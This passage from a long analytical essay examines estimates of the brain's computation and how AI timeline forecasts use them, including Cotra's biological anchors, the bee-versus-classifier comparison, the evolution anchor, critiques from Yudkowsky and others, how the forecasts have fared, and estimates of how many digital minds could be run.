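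Fudan's researchers used brain scans to estimate how many neurons each small region contains and how strongly regions connect, then adjusted their model until its activity resembled a person's fMRI signals during a visual task. The correlation between the model's activity and those signals was above 0.98 in the regions that received the input and 0.75 across the cortex. After further training, the model predicted how people would rate the emotional content of images, with a correlation of 0.655 between predicted and actual ratings.

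These correlations are a weaker test of the brain model than they seem. An fMRI signal changes slowly and averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, so a model could match it while getting every individual neuron wrong. The researchers had also fitted the model to signals of the same kind. A much smaller model of average activity might match the signal as well, and the comparison provides no evidence that simulating 86 billion separate neurons improved the match.

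The model couldn't have used a real person's wiring, because no one has mapped a whole human brain at the level of synapses. The largest piece mapped so far is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and its original release included only 104 neurons that people had fully checked. The largest such piece of mouse brain contains about 120,000 neurons. Simulations of whole mammalian brains therefore have to generate their connections from statistics, which leaves the wiring partly random, so there is no reason to expect them to see, remember or plan.

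No large simulation yet performs the tasks of the animal it represents. These networks would probably fail even with perfect models of neurons, so their failure isn't evidence that point neurons are too simple. For the same reason, running 86 billion neurons on existing hardware shows only that a computer can update that many neurons, not that 10^15 or 10^17 FLOP/s is enough for what a person can do.

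A convincing test of a brain simulation would have to cover many behaviours. In 2023, Zador and colleagues suggested an "embodied Turing test", which a virtual animal passes if nobody can distinguish its behaviour from a real animal's, even in unfamiliar surroundings. Their example was an artificial beaver that builds dams. The test is still mostly a proposal. The ZAPBench benchmark is more developed, but it tests only whether a model can predict 30 seconds of activity in a larval zebrafish's neurons from the previous 10.

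Simulations of the fly and the zebrafish are the most likely to pass a broad test first. In a May 2026 overview, the Allen Institute reported estimates that full emulations of both brains could be ready in three to eight years, and that a human brain emulation is likely a few decades away. The estimates come from people who work on the problem, including one of the institute's researchers. If they succeed with either animal, they could simplify the model step by step, as Sandberg and Bostrom proposed, and check each version against the animal's behaviour. That would be a far more direct test of Carlsmith's assumptions about how much detail is needed than a larger simulation could provide.

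## How AI forecasts use brain and animal estimates

Forecasters use the brain estimate to guess how large an AI model must be to do what people do, and then how much computation it would take to train one. The best-known such forecast is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), one of the projects behind Carlsmith's investigation. An anchor is a quantity from biology, such as the brain's FLOP/s, that serves as the starting point for a guess. According to Astral Codex Ten's long review, *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy asked Cotra in 2020 to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model with the methods of 2020, and then when someone could afford that much. By transformative she meant able to speed up economic growth about tenfold.

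### From a brain to a trained model

Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 10^15 FLOP/s. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, or 10^16 FLOP per second of thinking at human speed, because of how AI designs in 2020 seemed to compare with the brain's.

The model also needs parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, which roughly correspond to synaptic weights. Ordinary neural networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each input. Cotra expected 0.1 to 10 inputs per second to be enough, partly because people speak about 2.5 words a second and react in about a quarter of a second. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP/s per parameter. She settled on about 30, which implies 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses she assumed for a human brain.

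Larger models need more training data. Cotra used a formula fitted to existing systems:

> training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8

F is the model's FLOP per second at human speed and P is its number of parameters. K × P^0.8 is the number of training examples, and K is 1,700 in one of her worked examples. H is the horizon, the number of seconds the model must act before feedback shows whether it did well. Predicting the next word has a horizon of about a second, while learning to run a company might have one of years. With a horizon of one year, the formula gives:

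> 10^16 × (3 × 10^7) × 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^38 FLOP

Cotra used ranges instead of single values and got a median of about 10^38. She was very unsure of the horizon, so she split this approach into three hypotheses and added three others. The table lists her median for each hypothesis and the probability she gave that it best describes the computation required.

| Hypothesis | What it starts from | Median training FLOP | Probability |
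| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | Computation in a brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain FLOP/s, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain FLOP/s, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain FLOP/s, feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 45% with the next row |
| Long horizon | Brain FLOP/s, feedback after months or years | 10^38 | See above |
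| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution figure is too low, as Epoch AI's guide to the report, *Grokking Bioanchors*, also explains.

The formula magnifies errors in the brain estimate. If the estimated FLOP/s is ten times higher, the model has ten times the parameters and needs about six times as many training examples, so training takes about 60 times as much computation. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for running a brain model spans four orders of magnitude, which becomes more than seven for training under the three horizon hypotheses.

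### A human lifetime of computation

The lifetime total is simpler. Cotra assumed that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity:

> 10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Carlsmith's range would give anything from 10^22 to 10^26.

Cotra didn't expect 10^24 FLOP to be enough, and put the median for this hypothesis at 10^27 FLOP, because AI systems had learned from far more experience than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which she estimated would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, had 10,000 lifetimes of practice. Babies may also start with knowledge that evolution built into their brains, such as a sense of what faces look like. She also thought that companies would already have trained a transformative model if doing so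 took little computation, so she ruled out anything below the 10^23 FLOP used for AlphaStar and gave less weight to amounts up to 10^27. This raised the median to 10^28.

Training runs have since passed the raw lifetime total. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of the forecast on Astral Codex Ten, gives about 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 and cites data from the research institute Epoch AI showing that training computation grew 3.6 times a year. At that rate, the largest runs would have passed 10^24 FLOP by about 2022 and reached 2 × 10^26 by 2026. The 2026 figure is extrapolated from the trend and could easily be off by a factor of a few. It is 200 times the lifetime total and exceeds even the total for a brain that needs 10^17 FLOP/s.

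Training runs have passed 10^24 FLOP without a tenfold jump in economic growth, so this much computation was not enough with the methods available at the time. This doesn't refute Cotra's version of the lifetime hypothesis, whose median is still about 50 times higher than the extrapolated figure. It also doesn't test the brain estimate, because a training run can match a human lifetime's computation with a model much smaller than a brain and much more experience. GPT-3's training, for example, used about 10^12 FLOP for each second a person would need to read the same text. That is a thousandth of the 10^15 estimated for the brain, but the text would take a person 100 lifetimes to read.

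### Bees, mice and image classifiers

If the human brain's FLOP/s is a fair guide to how large a model must be to match human abilities, the same should hold for other animals, and AI systems that use as much computation as a bee's brain should be about as capable as a bee. Cotra wrote that by this standard the models of 2020 should be somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, and that this was not obviously inconsistent with what people observed.

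She also used both animals to explain why AI systems were poor at picking up new skills. Mice can learn complex behaviours, but she thought the evidence for smaller animals was more ambiguous. She guessed that a model able to learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person would need to be between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with at least 10^11 FLOP/s and 3 × 10^9 parameters. With a horizon of one hour, her formula gives 2 × 10^25 FLOP for training, which she priced at $200 million. (Her printed calculation has 10^11 where the parameter count belongs, but the answer matches 3 × 10^9.) Nobody had spent that much on training such a model, so the lack of one was not evidence against the framework.

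The guess depends on a rough estimate of the mouse brain's computation. Cotra used 10^12 synapses and one FLOP per synapse per second, but the density measured in mouse cortex implies about a fifth as many synapses.

Eleni Shor, an intern at Open Philanthropy, tested the comparison for bees. She chose few-shot image classification, in which the learner sees one or a few examples of each category and then sorts new images. Researchers had studied this task in both bees and machines, and learning from few examples seems relevant to human work.

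For the bees, Shor relied on a 2004 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. A bee entered a maze, saw a sample picture, and then flew on to four more pictures, each above a tube. The tube under the matching picture led to sugar water. The pictures showed star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems or landscapes. The bees trained only on exact matches, making about 80 rewarded visits over three days, and were then tested on choosing a different picture of the same kind as the sample. They chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Shor calculated that, from the bee's distance, each picture looked like an image of 20 by 20 pixels.

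The classifier, published by Lee and colleagues in 2019, sorted 32-by-32-pixel images into five categories with 72.8% accuracy after one example of each. Shor estimated that the bees' 60% accuracy with four choices was equivalent to about 55% with five, though the two kinds of flower made the bees' task harder in another way.

She then estimated the computation for one image. The classifier needed about 2 × 10^7 FLOP. For the bee, she applied Carlsmith's figures for human neurons to a million neurons and a billion synapses, which gave about 1.3 × 10^10 FLOP/s. She counted a third of this, because the parts of the brain that she thought did most of the visual processing and learning take up about a third of its volume:

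> 4 × 10^9 FLOP/s × 5 seconds = 2 × 10^10 FLOP

The bee used 1,000 times as much computation as the classifier and performed slightly worse. If human brains are equally inefficient, a transformative model might need only 10^10 to 10^14 FLOP/s. Using that range in Cotra's forecast moved the median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2035. Shor advised readers to move the date only to about 2045.

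Her caution was justified. The five seconds are a guess, because the experiment didn't record how long a choice took. The classifier only classifies, while the bee was also flying, navigating and remembering where it had found sugar. Bees also need far fewer practice tasks than the classifier, and the calculation leaves out the computation used to train the classifier. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, guessed that a fair comparison would shrink the factor of 1,000 to about 20. The result depends even more on how the bee's computation is counted. If every synapse is updated each millisecond, the bee's total from the earlier table is 3.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and by the same calculation the bee would use almost 300,000 times as much computation as the classifier.

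The result therefore provides little information about exactly how brains compare with AI systems, but it is evidence against the view that AI needs far more computation than an animal for the same narrow task. Shor took it as mild support for Cotra's method, because a 1,000-fold difference is no larger than the uncertainty in the brain estimates.

### The sum over evolution

Cotra's highest anchor treats evolution as one long training run. She multiplied the time since the first neurons by the computation going on in all animals' brains at a typical moment. Animals split from other complex life around 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. For most of that time, she reasoned, the average ancestor was tiny, so she used nematodes, the group of small worms that includes *C. elegans*. About 10^21 of them are alive at any time, and she gave each one 10^4 FLOP/s:

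> 10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^25 FLOP/s
>
> 10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

Everything here depends on the worm figure of 10^4 FLOP/s. Cotra's note cites about 7,500 synapses for *C. elegans*, so this figure allows a little over one FLOP per synapse per second. The worm totals calculated earlier are much higher, because most of a worm's neurons don't spike and need continuous updates.

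| Figure for one worm | FLOP/s per worm | All worms, FLOP/s | Evolution total, FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra's | 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^41 |
| Neurons only, updated every millisecond | 4 × 10^6 | 4 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^43 |
| Neurons and synapses, updated every millisecond | 7 × 10^7 | 7 × 10^28 | 7 × 10^44 |

The number of worms adds another factor of ten in each direction, since the estimates run from 10^20 to 10^22.

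In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to avoid counting neurons by estimating how much energy animals have used and converting it to FLOP at the human rate of FLOP per joule. The version published by Planned Obsolescence gives upper limits of 2 × 10^40 FLOP from the calories animals consumed and 6 × 10^40 from the energy their brains used. These are upper limits only if other animals get less computation from each joule than people do. A fruit fly seems to get about twice as much by the event-based figures, even when the energy its muscles use is included. The limits also depend on the human brain estimate, so an estimate of 10^17 FLOP/s would raise them a hundredfold.

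The forecaster Nuño Sempere raised a different objection in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022). Sempere accepted the calculation of what the brains did but pointed out that a computer repeating evolution would also have to simulate the world in which the animals evolved. If simulating the world may take no more computation than simulating the brains, each worm's surroundings get at most 10^4 FLOP/s under Cotra's figures. At 30 frames a second, the rate of the BAAIWorm simulation, that is about 330 FLOP per frame, hardly enough to move a few dozen particles.

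A commenter on the forum version of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* questioned whether the environment would take a larger share of the computation than it does in ordinary AI training. The AI could play fairly simple games for an enormous length of time, with no need for detailed soil and water. This seems right if the goal is to produce intelligence with as little computation as possible. But nobody knows whether simple games would produce it, and the evolution total was attractive because evolution is known to have produced intelligence.

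Cotra listed reasons the total could be too high or too low. Natural selection didn't set population sizes to save computation, and researchers could select for intelligence much more directly than nature did. But simulating the chemistry of very simple ancestors might take more computation than simulating their few neurons. She put the chance that the true requirement is higher than the evolution figure at about 10%, and could see a case for 25%. She noted that AI had already matched some animal skills, such as recognising objects, with a tiny fraction of evolution's computation.

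### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety research, argued that such estimates are almost useless for predicting when AI will arrive. In his view, brains and AI systems use computation in unrelated ways, so we can't infer how much one needs from how much the other needs. The brain evolved through trial and error, engineers train models by gradient descent, and whoever builds the first human-level AI may use a method that nobody has thought of yet. Earlier forecasters had compared computers with a single running brain. Yudkowsky pointed out that Cotra's approach would take ten trillion times as much computation, so the adjustments between biology and AI affect the forecast far more than the biological estimates do.

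He also expected AI to arrive sooner than Cotra did, because he thought people would find better methods long before the old ones became affordable. This could be true even if his first claim is wrong.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, had called Cotra's forecast the most informative he knew, with caveats, in *Forecasting Transformative AI* on Cold Takes. He replied that Yudkowsky had mistaken a bound for a prediction. Cotra's report doesn't need AI to come from the methods of 2020. If those methods would work with some amount of computation, then AI should arrive by the time people can afford that amount, and a better method could only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky answered that, in that case, a forecast centred on 2050 is not a best guess, since everyone expects better methods.

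Karnofsky's reading is the more defensible use of a brain estimate, since Carlsmith's figure is also a claim about how much computation is enough to match the brain's performance on tasks. But that figure doesn't cover training, for which Cotra had to rely on either a trend from much smaller AI systems or the total computation over evolution, which includes a very uncertain estimate for worms. The bound is therefore much weaker for training an AI system than for running one, and the forecast depends on training.

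Part of the dispute is about whether brains are more efficient than computers, and people mean different things by "efficient". One meaning is arithmetic per unit of energy. A brain that uses 20 watts and matches 10^15 FLOP/s does the equivalent of 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. The V100 draws up to about 300 watts for its 10^14 FLOP/s, or 3 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, so the brain is about 150 times more efficient. If the brain matches only 10^13 FLOP/s, its advantage falls to about 1.5 times, so the comparison can't be settled without first settling the brain estimate.

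Yudkowsky's objection concerns efficiency in the sense of how much a system can do with each FLOP, which varies by task. Computers are far more efficient at multiplication, and a classifier beat Shor's bees with a thousandth of the computation, but GPT-3 needed 100 lifetimes of text and still couldn't do many things an adult can. Cotra cited a brief investigation in which Christiano found that artefacts tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. This is some reason to expect AI to need more computation than a brain, but the analogy is loose, and a factor of ten for the model's size is a guess that could be wrong by a factor of 100 or more.

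### How the forecast has fared

Cotra's forecast gave a median in the early 2050s. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, according to Astral Codex Ten. In a 2026 review, the blog wrote that the original date no longer seems plausible and that most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, gave 2043.

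The largest known error in the forecasts concerned algorithmic progress, not brains. Algorithmic progress is the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. In 2025 John Crox compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's data and found that both Cotra and Davidson had badly underestimated it. They expected an improvement of about 30% a year, while the data suggested 200%. Cotra had relied mainly on one paper about image classifiers and acknowledged that she had spent less time on this than on any other part of the model. With this and smaller errors corrected, effective computation, which counts both more hardware and better methods, grows by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of 3.6. Davidson's model then gives 2030.

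Growth rates matter this much because the gap between the AI of 2020 and the target is so large, about twelve orders of magnitude according to Astral Codex Ten. The industry would take about 22 years to close it if it grew by a factor of 3.6 each year, and about 12 years if it grew by a factor of 10.7.

The same arithmetic shows that even a large change in the brain estimate has little effect on the date, as long as the growth continues. If the brain needs 10^17 FLOP/s instead of 10^15, training takes about 4,000 times as much computation, which delays the result by six or seven years at the slower rate and three or four at the faster one. Shor's change to Cotra's full model had a larger effect. It shifted the date by 15 years for a factor of 1,000, presumably because growth slows in later decades in the full model.

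Astral Codex Ten also argues, too generously, that the anchors themselves have held up, because they match how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go. By the review's own account, human-level AI hasn't arrived, so nobody can compare the computation it took with any anchor. The review also says that events have ruled out the shortest horizon, since AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds or even hours, according to tests by the organisation METR. But Cotra's horizon is the delay before feedback in training, which can be much shorter than the tasks a model later performs. Her short-horizon hypothesis has a median of 10^31 FLOP, which no training run has come near.

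Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought Cotra's forecast was overconfident because it treated quantities such as algorithmic progress as single fixed values. Cotra used a wide distribution for the brain estimate but a single number for the rate of algorithmic progress, and that number turned out to be wrong. Hobbhahn's criticism also applies to many other uses of biological anchors.

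### Current uses of the figure

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model of AI automation. In the model, investment in chips and research produces AI that automates tasks, and the resulting economic growth pays for further investment. Like Cotra, whom it cites as an inspiration, it links AI's abilities to computation. More computation for training increases the share of tasks that AI can do, and more for running it increases the number of "digital workers". The model starts from the brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s and adjusts it upward.

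GATE includes some of the uncertainty in the original estimates, but mostly leaves it to users to explore. Its appendices give plausible ranges for the inputs, and anyone can change the amount of computation required for full automation and rerun the model. In the standard version, however, the economy's planner knows in advance how computation turns into automation. An optional add-on makes investors unsure of this and lets them learn over time. It shows how their uncertainty would affect investment, but not how far off the forecast could be. The curve from a single run doesn't show the four orders of magnitude in Carlsmith's range. If running a digital worker takes 100 times more computation than assumed, the same hardware supports a hundredth as many workers.

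Shiller uses the same 10^15 FLOP/s to estimate how many digital minds could exist. One of the paper's two methods projects the total capacity of AI chips, assumes what share of it will run digital minds, and converts the result into a number of individuals. The other estimates the demand for digital minds for each type of use. Together they suggest hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and possibly billions by 2050.

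The conversion is very sensitive to the brain figure. A cluster the size of Colossus, with about 10^20 FLOP/s, could run 100,000 minds at 10^15 FLOP/s each. At 10^13 it could run 10 million, and at 10^17 only 1,000. Shiller acknowledges uncertainty on this scale by giving a 95% interval of several orders of magnitude. But that interval also has to cover uncertainty about demand and chip production, and Carlsmith's range alone would account for four orders of magnitude.

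The choice of estimate also affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that computation probably won't limit the number of digital minds. Running 100 million of them at once would take a thousand such clusters if each mind needs 10^15 FLOP/s, but 100,000 clusters if each needs 10^17. In the second case, computation could easily limit the number of minds, unless most of them were idle most of the time.

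However, a digital mind in Shiller's sense may need far less computation than a brain. The definition rests on visible traits, such as lasting goals, a stable personality and the ability to learn, and a system can qualify without having all of them. Even an unintelligent system counts if it has a coherent personality and learns from its interactions. Shiller expects virtual friends and personal assistants to be the most numerous kind in the typical case, and one model may serve many users at once. For such systems, the computation that real products use per conversation would be a better starting point than any estimate for the human brain.
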